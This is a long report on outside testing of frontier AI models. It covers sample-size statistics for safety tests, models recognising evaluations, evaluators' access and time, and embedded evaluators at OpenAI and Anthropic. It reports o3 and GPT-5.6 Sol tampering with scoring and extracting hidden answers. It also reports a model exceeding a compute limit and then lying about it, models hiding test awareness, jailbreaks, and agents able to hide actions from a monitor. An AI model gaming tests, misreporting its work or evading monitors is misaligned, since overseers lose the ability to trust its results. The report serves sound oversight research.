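The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

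| Clean tests | Highest failure rate they leave open | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |

A model can pass 300 tests without a failure and still fail 10,000 times in a million uses. If a model fails once in 10,000 uses, an evaluator needs about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. With 300 tests, the chance is about 3%.

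The last row of the table corresponds to a threshold used by OpenAI researchers. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) planned in advance to check whether any new kind of misbehaviour occurred in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. Reading 100,000 conversations by hand is impractical, so work on this scale relies on AI graders, which make mistakes. If a grader catches only half of the failures, 300 apparently clean tests are compatible with a failure rate as high as 2%, rather than 1%.

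The formula holds only if the tests are independent and are a random sample of real use. Running one prompt 300 times mostly provides information about that prompt. A bound on the average failure rate offers little protection against an attacker, who searches for a failing input and then uses it repeatedly. Che and colleagues note that there are vastly more possible strings of 20 tokens, the word fragments that models process, than particles in the known universe, so they treat the worst behaviour found in a prompt test as a lower bound on the worst the model can do.

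### Tests that do not resemble real use

Evaluators usually write difficult or dangerous test cases rather than sampling at random from real use, because these cases matter most and a random sample would contain very few of them. This is a good way to find faults, but it gives a poor estimate of how often those faults will occur. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test.

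Williams and colleagues tried to solve this by replaying real conversations. They took ChatGPT conversations stripped of identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. When the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly in 92% of comparable cases, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts.

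Its forecasts of the rates themselves were weaker, on average no better than simply assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called "calculator hacking". The method predicted it in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases, but it occurred in 35.2, about 21 times as often. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the test environment and the live product. Even a sample of real use can therefore produce inaccurate forecasts if the model's tools work differently in the test. Outside evaluators also lack these private conversations, although the researchers found that a public collection gave weaker but still useful forecasts.

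### Models that recognise a test

A test is also less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which came from tests. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each family of closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

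These figures probably overstate how well models recognize tests in practice, because the question raises the possibility of a test. Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper limit, provided the models answer honestly. The real conversations they used came from public sources and may not resemble any company's traffic.

Models mention such suspicions much less often when nobody asks. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found suspicion of a test in the visible reasoning for 19% of hazardous tasks that needed a single reply and 6% of those in which the model acted step by step. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, accounted for most of these cases. It behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused this difference, tests would make the model look safer than it is in real use. The difference does not prove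 that it did, because the more obviously artificial tasks may also have been easier to handle safely.

Other findings suggest a smaller effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises research that distinguishes recognising a test from acting on that recognition. In one study it cites, only five of 25 models showed a compliance gap of more than 1 percent. In another, a model's stated suspicion had limited effect on its behaviour. Recognition is therefore a reason to give a good result less weight, but not to discard it, and how much less has to be based on measurements of the particular model.

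Some recent models' awareness of being tested is already enough to spoil a comparison. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of part of their study because it was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust the results. They also suspect that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 behaved better partly because it was aware that it might be under evaluation.

Recognising that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse, because it may conclude that nothing it does in a simulation matters. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) accepts that this may have contributed to some of Astra's actions, but still considers the behaviour concerning, partly because Astra broke the test's explicit limits. The Mythos 5 incident supports this view, because that model described the people it was attacking as simulated when they were real. A developer therefore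 can't dismiss bad behaviour in a test by saying the model knew it was a test, since the model may also mistake a real situation for a test.

The study of the incident also shows why questioning a model is a poor substitute for observing its behavior. Six of the seven models in its main comparison frequently went ahead with the simulated attack in circumstances where they said, when asked directly, that it would harm real people.

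The obvious way to make tests harder for models to recognise is to make them more realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) surveys several ways to do this, including using a real product's instructions and tools and replaying records of real use. Much of this material belongs to the developers, so evaluators with little access will also tend to have tests that models can recognise more easily.

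### Skill and time

As in red teaming, a negative result depends on how well the evaluator looked. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 identified almost none of the material from two benchmarks as a test when asked about the motive behind the task, but about 90% or more of the same material when asked where it came from. A report that a model "could not" do something should therefore describe what the evaluator tried, so that readers can judge whether someone more skilful might succeed.

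Evaluators need time to test a model well. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that some evaluators have had a week. They write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or repeat tests that went wrong. A rushed evaluator may therefore miss a dangerous ability or mistake a lucky answer for one.

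### The security case against access

Developers have serious reasons to limit what outsiders see. The most obvious is to protect the model's weights, because anyone who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. Even partial access can reveal trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues explain that the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can be enough to work out details of its size and design. An evaluator that works for several companies might also carry knowledge from one to another. Some information is hazardous, such as a list of weaknesses in a safety filter, and a helpful-only model could assist a malicious evaluator. Setting up and supervising access also takes staff time. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) accordingly supports third-party assessments that are "rigorous, secure, and fit-for-purpose", but only "where appropriate".

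The risk of theft is a strong reason not to give evaluators a copy of the weights, but a weaker reason to refuse white-box tests. Casper and colleagues propose that evaluators run these tests through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. Evaluators could also develop a test on a mock model, then submit it to run on the real one. For unrestricted work, they could use a secure room at the company, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear sites. But building interfaces that are both flexible and secure is still a research problem, and secure hardware has so far been tried only with small systems.

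The usual tools for protecting trade secrets are confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, logs of who opened which file, and conflict-of-interest rules. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers. They concede that a company may find it harder to enforce its rules on auditors than on its own staff without some legal backing.

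Companies and evaluators can share hazardous information with fewer people. When Anthropic and the UK institute investigated the Mythos 5 incident together, a few researchers on each side read the full transcripts and a larger group saw redacted versions. Brundage and colleagues add that a secure test environment should also protect the evaluator by preventing the company from watching the tests and preparing its next model for them.

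The demand on staff time is harder to remove. Standard terms would shorten negotiations, and a single contact person could handle requests, but a longer test still occupies staff and may delay a release. This is a reason to reserve the deepest access for the models and claims that carry the most risk, as Charnock and colleagues suggest.

Some disputes over access will remain because the danger depends on the particular request. Casper and colleagues say that sharing a small subset of a model's weights may be harmless, while sharing certain calculations based on the weights could let someone reconstruct them. They want a procedure that lets a company object to a specific request and have someone else decide. Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as auditors in other fields do.

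## Outside tests of models: the record since 2023

The team that later became METR published its first findings on 17 March 2023. It had tested whether early versions of GPT-4 and Claude could gather resources and copy themselves without human help, and judged that neither could. METR's list of evaluations now has 15 entries. It carried out 12 of them with the model's developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without their developers. xAI has given METR access and free usage, but the list has no reports on models from xAI, Google or Meta.

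When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said that the UK AI Security Institute had received early access and that Apollo Research was among the outside groups that had assessed the model.

In the table, "not stated" means the accounts discussed below omit the detail, and "none known" means there is no public evidence of an effect.

| Model | Date | Evaluator | Access | Time allowed | What was published | Effect on release |
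|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude | March 2023 | The team that became METR | Early versions | Not stated | The team's findings | None known |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | November 2024 | UK and US institutes | Model before release | Not stated | Joint results, after release | None known |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs, both institutes | Early checkpoints; for METR, some internal test results | 15 days for METR | METR's report; OpenAI's summaries | None known |
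| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR, SecureBio and others | Early checkpoints; chain of thought for some | Not stated | METR's report, with redactions | None known |
| Gemini 3 | November 2025 | UK institute, Apollo Research and others | Early access; depth not stated | Not stated | Google's statement | None known |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | UK institute, SecureBio | Model and safeguards, but no proper test of the final safeguards | Not stated | The institute's findings | OpenAI says it repaired a safeguard |
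| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | METR, Apollo Research | For METR, final checkpoint, "railfree" version and chain of thought | Not stated | METR's report, after OpenAI's approval | None known |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR, Frontier Design | For METR, the model through an interface | 10 business days for METR | METR's summary, which Anthropic could edit | None known |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | SecureBio, UK institute | Model before release | Four business days for SecureBio, of five agreed | The UK institute's study | None known |
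| xAI's models | Undated | METR | Access and free usage; depth not stated | Not stated | No report on METR's list | None known |

### The UK institute's wait for access

After the Bletchley summit of November 2023, the British government presented testing before release as one of the summit's main achievements. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading companies were still not allowing it. Google DeepMind had given the UK institute something close to access before release, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was attractive in principle but very hard to carry out. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies facing separate demands in every country and described the US institute as Meta's main partner.

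Whether the companies had broken a promise depends on how one reads the Bletchley statement, which set no deadline. The government could fairly say that the companies had agreed to tests before release, and a company could just as fairly reply that it had agreed to work on such tests and was doing so.

Both objections had some merit. Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before launch, but that is a reason to build testing into the release schedule, which a willing company could do. Clegg's objection is much weaker if governments test together.

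Anthropic worked with the UK institute before releasing the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and the UK and US institutes then jointly tested the upgraded version. According to FedScoop, this was the first evaluation the US institute had produced. The testers compared the model with its predecessor and two OpenAI models in biology, cybersecurity and software development. The upgraded model did worse than human experts on biological research questions, though it beat them in some cases when it could use specialist software. It completed 90% of the cybersecurity tasks meant for non-experts and 36% of those at apprentice level. The testers also got past its safeguards and obtained "answers that should have been prevented", which they described as consistent with earlier research on such weaknesses.

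The institutes published these results about a month after Anthropic released the model, so customers could not consider them at launch. The figures are now out of date as a measure of what AI can do. In April 2026 the UK institute reported that GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take an expert 20 hours.

### o3: 15 days, and a question the test could not answer

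By 2025 the debate had shifted from whether outside testers got access to how long they had. In April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4 but by 2025 sometimes had less than a week.

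OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini the following week. OpenAI wrote in their system card that METR's work spanned 15 days, and METR described its time as short. METR tested earlier checkpoints, and OpenAI supplied some of its own test results to help METR interpret its findings.

METR's main measure was the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. For o3 it was about an hour and a half. METR also caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of its attempts. In one task, o3 was supposed to make a calculation on a graphics processor run faster. In 5 of 24 runs it instead tampered with the scoring, for example by altering the timer to record an implausibly short time. METR scored these runs zero.

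A model that can push its score up in this way might also hold its score down. METR saw no sign in o3's outputs that it was underperforming on purpose, but by OpenAI's account of the report, such behaviour would not necessarily show there. Detecting it reliably would probably require analysis of the model's internal reasoning. More testing time would have helped METR bring out more of o3's abilities, but would not have given it access to that reasoning. METR did not think the results showed that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk. But it held that outsiders can give only limited assurances from capability tests on a fully trained model, and suggested testing models during development as well.

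Apollo Research's work on the same two models showed why that reasoning matters. Apollo gave a model 100 computing credits for a task that needed more and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500, then told an administrator who asked about it that it had stayed within the original limit. Apollo thought such scheming was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm but could cause smaller harms without proper monitoring.

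Four months later, METR was able to examine GPT-5's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), it used AI to review what the model had written, which helped it conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

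METR had to trust OpenAI about some of those answers, and readers of the public report cannot judge them for themselves. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the material removed from the report included details and specific wording of the checklist, and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He said that no redaction had affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that this kind of review was reasonable for a public document not intended as robust formal oversight. Nothing suggests he is wrong, but the public has to trust METR about the redactions.

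METR then used GPT-5 as a baseline. It had already found that further small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to lead to automated AI research or to models copying themselves out of human control. When it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it therefore mainly had to establish that the new model was a small improvement. METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model low-risk in both respects. This method is efficient for frequent releases, but it works only as long as each new model can be measured.

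### GPT-5.6 Sol: deep access and no robust measurement

That condition did not hold in June 2026. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to selected partners on 26 June (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*), and METR published its evaluation the same day. METR had received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software for outside testers (METR, 2026). OpenAI had also updated its answers to a questionnaire from the pilot of METR's Frontier Risk Report. This was far more than METR had for o3.

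METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests.

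The result then depended on how METR counted these attempts:

| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

A simplified example shows how the estimates can differ so much. Suppose a model tries ten day-long tasks. It solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds on three of ten, so its 50% horizon is below a day. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds on eight of ten, and if the evaluator discards the attempts that involved cheating, it succeeds on three of five. Both of the last two methods put the horizon above a day. The problem was worse in METR's data, because discarding those attempts left several of the most informative long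 tasks with no data. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheats may have been able to solve the task honestly, so METR's usual rule can make it look less capable than it is. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

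In June 2025 METR had already described "increasingly clear examples" of models trying to cheat on its tasks to get impossibly high scores. In the Sol report, it cautioned that the wording of a task and the prompts around it can influence how often a model cheats, so the rate depends partly on the test.

Although it had no reliable figure, METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks. It did not believe that Sol met the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, the higher of two levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based these conclusions on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both are relevant, but the scores came from the company under test, and a trend is a poor guide to a model that might depart from it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July,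 gives the company's judgment that Sol did not reach even the lower level, High, which is a stronger claim than METR made.

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved. It reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring picked up cheating and attempts at concealment, it would probably also pick up more dangerous tendencies, such as a systematic pursuit of power. OpenAI had published some of the evidence itself. In a simulation based on its employees' coding tasks, in about one in 400 cases Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to.

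Transformer was less reassured. Apollo Research had found that Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 did. This could mean that Sol notices tests less often, or that it notices them without mentioning them. METR raised a similar possibility about future models. It wrote that it could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to evade detection. It also wrote that a traditional test before release cannot settle the matter without deep access to the company's internal systems.

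The terms of publication also limit how far readers can rely on the report. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve it. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it did not change any conclusions at their request. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

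### Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, METR asked narrower questions about Claude Opus 5.5, namely whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing it. METR (2026) had API access for 10 business days and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR was not paid for the work and called it preliminary. Its access must have begun before Amodei's pledge of 12 September, and the terms followed the older pattern, in which METR wrote a draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

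According to Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic's announcement presented the model as thoroughly tested, including by METR and a second evaluator, Frontier Design. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the company's internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development, and that external testing had "produced findings consistent with this determination". But METR had written that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that its summary did not assess the model's alignment. A finding can be consistent with a company's claim without confirming it, and a reader who knows only that METR tested the model could easily assume it had checked more than it did.

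The tests of GPT-6 Astra in the same month also differed in scope, from SecureBio's shortened biology work to the UK institute's study of unsanctioned attacks. If the developer wrote in a system card only that outsiders had tested the model, the statement would be true of either test.

METR continues to look for better measures. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that tests of public models showed the abilities most relevant to AI research improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

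### Who decides that a model is ready

The evaluators did get a clear result for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. The UK institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had dealt with the weakness, and that its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the final safeguards blocked all verified high-severity cybersecurity jailbreaks. But the institute was unable to run proper tests "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration", according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

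The safeguards mattered a great deal for GPT-5.5 because the institute rated it the most capable model in the world on individual cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic had kept a model of similar ability from the general public, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and relied on the safeguards to reserve the most dangerous uses for vetted customers.

In Transformer, Shakeel Hashim argued that no developer, including OpenAI, should decide whether such a model is safe to release. He accepted that GPT-5.5 might be perfectly safe, but objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for it and that the company had no obligation to listen to the institute. The institute could tell OpenAI what it had found and publish a result, but it could not hold back the model.

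There is a case for leaving the decision with the company. OpenAI also monitors users' requests and bans suspicious accounts, and a jailbreak test does not measure how much protection that adds. OpenAI says it later changed the version of the safeguards that had the weakness, so the result is not direct evidence about the product on sale. A government with a veto would need to be able to judge many releases quickly, and mistakenly blocking one would also do harm.

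These points support giving the company a say, but they do not explain why the institute, whose experts had just found a serious fault in six hours, could not check the repair. A promise to let the finder of such a fault test the final safeguards before launch might have delayed OpenAI by some days, but it would have addressed much of Hashim's objection without giving any government a veto. The same gap existed a year earlier, when OpenAI gave the UK institute "an early version of the safeguards" to test for o3 and o4-mini.

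### Whether a test has delayed or changed a release

There is no public evidence that an outside evaluator's result postponed the launch of any model in the table. A delay could have gone unreported, because evaluators work under confidentiality agreements and a company can move an unannounced launch date without telling anyone. The timing of most reports also makes an effect harder to see. METR dates its reports on o3, GPT-5 and Opus 5.5 to the day each model came out, so the public learned of those findings after the decision to release had been made. METR had sent OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before the release. METR published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol about two weeks before the general release in July, while only selected partners had the model, but nothing public suggests that the report changed OpenAI's plans.

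Most of what the public knows about smaller changes comes from the companies. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that outside assessments had "shaped deployment decisions", but did not describe a release that it had delayed or cancelled because of one. There is independent evidence of the fault in GPT-5.5, but the only evidence of the repair is OpenAI's statement. Brundage and colleagues also report that developers fixed problems found by government institutes, but those fixes are also hard to check.

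OpenAI's best-documented example is gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI tested how dangerous the model could become if a malicious user trained it further. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods over several weeks. Their comments led OpenAI to change the final experiment, but it documented no resulting change to the model or its release date. OpenAI also recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it rejected the others, so readers can see how it responded to their criticism.

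The clearest case of an outside body changing a model's availability came after launch, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (News Anyway, 2026). The order required an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. Anthropic maintained that the order rested on a misunderstanding about a possible jailbreak of Fable 5. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the department lifted the controls on 30 June and that access began to return the next day. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's products, but Mythos 5 returned only to a vetted group of American organisations.

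This shows that a government can take a frontier model off the market within a day. It is weaker evidence about testing, because News Anyway does not attribute the order to an evaluation by CAISI or anyone else. The reason for lifting the order is also unclear. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that officials had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. That wording leaves open whether Anthropic had changed the models, strengthened their safeguards or persuaded the department that the original fear was mistaken.

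## Evaluators working inside the company

Until 2026, third-party evaluators mostly worked outside the company and tested a model shortly before it went on sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in the models' development.

### What embedding adds

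Companies use their models internally long before they sell them, and Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe failures could happen in that period. A model with hidden aims might start running on company computers outside the company's controls, or interfere with the training of its successor.

Many risks also depend on the company's procedures. A monitor that reads the actions of AI agents does little good if it doesn't cover half the agents, or if nobody responds to its alarms. An outside tester can't learn either fact by testing the model. An evaluator inside the company can ask the engineer who runs the monitor which agents it misses, then read the code to check the answer. Employees can also point out problems the evaluator had not thought of. They "help you find your blind spots", Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in an interview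 that Boise State Public Radio published.

Apollo's third argument is that embedding helps with models that recognise a test, because the company has records of what its models did on real tasks in everyday work. Apollo had an interest in making these arguments because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the Hugging Face case supports them.

### The comparison with bank examiners

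Anthropic's comparison with banking refers to the permanent inspectors regulators station in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is a good one as far as presence goes. An examiner who stays can follow a decision as the company makes it, come back with further questions, and notice when practice drifts from the written procedure.

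METR lacks the legal powers of a bank supervisor. A supervisor can demand records and order a bank to change its conduct, and the bank cannot end an examination it dislikes. Anthropic chose METR, which has only the powers granted by its agreement with the company.

The small size of the team is another weakness. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag about the METR team. Large banks get teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience behind them. Krell expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and leave some things unreviewed. He is probably right about the volume, but six people can still examine a few questions well, as long as they, not the company, choose the questions.

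The AI scheme is more open in one respect, because METR publishes its reports, while bank examiners' reports are normally confidential. METR cannot order a company to do anything, so most of its leverage comes from publication, and the terms of publication matter more than they would for a bank examiner.

### Two short visits to OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident was an early, improvised case of evaluators working inside a company. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research went to OpenAI's premises, at first for only two days. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones. Their access was of limited use because they didn't have enough time to read the material. Greenblatt later wrote that the output of the AI agents they used for much of the analysis was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really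 hard to understand".

The METR and Redwood exercise against OpenAI's agent-monitoring system was a separate pilot with more time and a narrower subject. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that it ran from 21 July to 11 August and focused on how much of the agents' work the system monitored and whether agents could in principle disable or subvert it. The two researchers could read OpenAI's internal code and documentation, as well as the monitor's instructions and settings. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

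The two researchers were accompanied on site and worked on OpenAI-issued devices that never left the building, according to a Reuters report carried by the Singaporean news outlet CNA. These precautions address companies' fear that evaluators could take their secrets to rivals, while still giving evaluators access to the code.

The researchers wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI's research and security staff, but agreed to give the public only a broad summary. It appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. One of the weaknesses they found would have let agents hide many of their actions. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the patches, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's statement that they worked, as it had with the repair to GPT-5.5's safeguards in April.

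OpenAI could also redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose any redactions. Readers therefore can't tell whether the summary is brief because the researchers wrote it that way or because OpenAI removed something. CNA reports that METR and Redwood expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

### The argument over publication

Greater transparency required negotiation. In the October talks over what evaluators could publish, the companies said they were worried about trade secrets. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters, in a story carried by CNA, that some of these secrets also bear on a model's risks. For example, a rival could copy a more efficient training method, but the method is also evidence of how soon more dangerous models will arrive.

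On 14 October METR published the terms it wanted from developers. It asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters. Private interviews would let employees speak without a manager in the room. With timely publication, readers would see findings while they still described the company's current practice. A company could still withhold information or access under the last term, but readers would know that it had.

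METR also proposed that month that, for experiments on unreleased models, evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", as quoted by Mother Jones. This is a practical definition of "employee-like" because it compares the evaluator with a particular kind of employee. An accountant's access, for example, would be of little use to someone investigating a training run.

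A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the day after METR published its terms.

### Anthropic's terms of 15 October

Six METR employees received the promised access, along with Anthropic computers and office space. UA.News reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This encouragement is weaker than a right to private interviews, but it shows employees that answering METR's questions is part of their normal work.

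METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly. METR has similar publication rights, with no company veto and redactions only in narrow categories, so it differs from the middle tier mainly in the depth of its access.

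SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. According to CNA, Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. Starting small with a new partner is sensible, but SecureBio now has to write a frank review while Anthropic decides whether to move it to a higher tier. Anthropic could remove much of the pressure on SecureBio by publishing the criteria for promotion in advance.

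Anthropic says an evaluator needs expertise in assessing frontier models and must be independent of the company, so it cannot hold shares in the company. These criteria are reasonable, but Anthropic wrote them and decides who meets them.

Reports differ on how the three exclusions (customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture) apply. Reuters' later account describes them as off limits to METR. An earlier version, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, lists them as grounds for redaction and mentions only "certain" details of architecture. METR can still use a model's design in reaching a conclusion if it can see the design but not publish it, but it may have to leave some questions unanswered if it cannot see the design at all.

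Each exclusion has a good reason but could still hide something important. Customers expect privacy, but misuse of a model shows up in their conversations, and an evaluator that can't read those conversations must rely on the company's figures. A model's architecture is among a developer's most valuable secrets, but it can affect whether the model reasons in text that a monitor can read. Legal privilege may be the most troublesome exclusion. Companies often have lawyers direct the inquiry after a serious incident, and the lawyers may then treat much of what they collect as privileged. Unless Anthropic keeps the technical record separate from the legal advice, METR could see less about the most important incidents than about others.

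### A first long report from inside Anthropic

On 5 November METR published a long assessment of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

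METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and said a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. The estimate rests partly on an index that combines scores from many tests. METR calculated that Anthropic's scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

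Evaluators inside the company could see the scores of unreleased models, which an outside evaluator would not have had. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that those scores no longer fit the view that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. With public models alone, he writes, one could still argue for that view.

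METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this at the top and includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR wrote that some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

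METR reported no convincing evidence that a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas would significantly slow Anthropic within 12 months. This is one of its most worrying conclusions, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. An economist who thinks METR overlooked a bottleneck therefore cannot check whether METR considered it. METR said the public had to rely on its judgement "more than we consider ideal".

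Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details of what drives the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about.

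The argument about the roadmap is a good reason not to publish the full report, because a faster race is the danger under discussion, but it doesn't rule out a limited audience. Anthropic could show the unredacted report to a government institute or a second evaluator, which could then say publicly whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. This would only slightly increase the number of people who know the redacted information.

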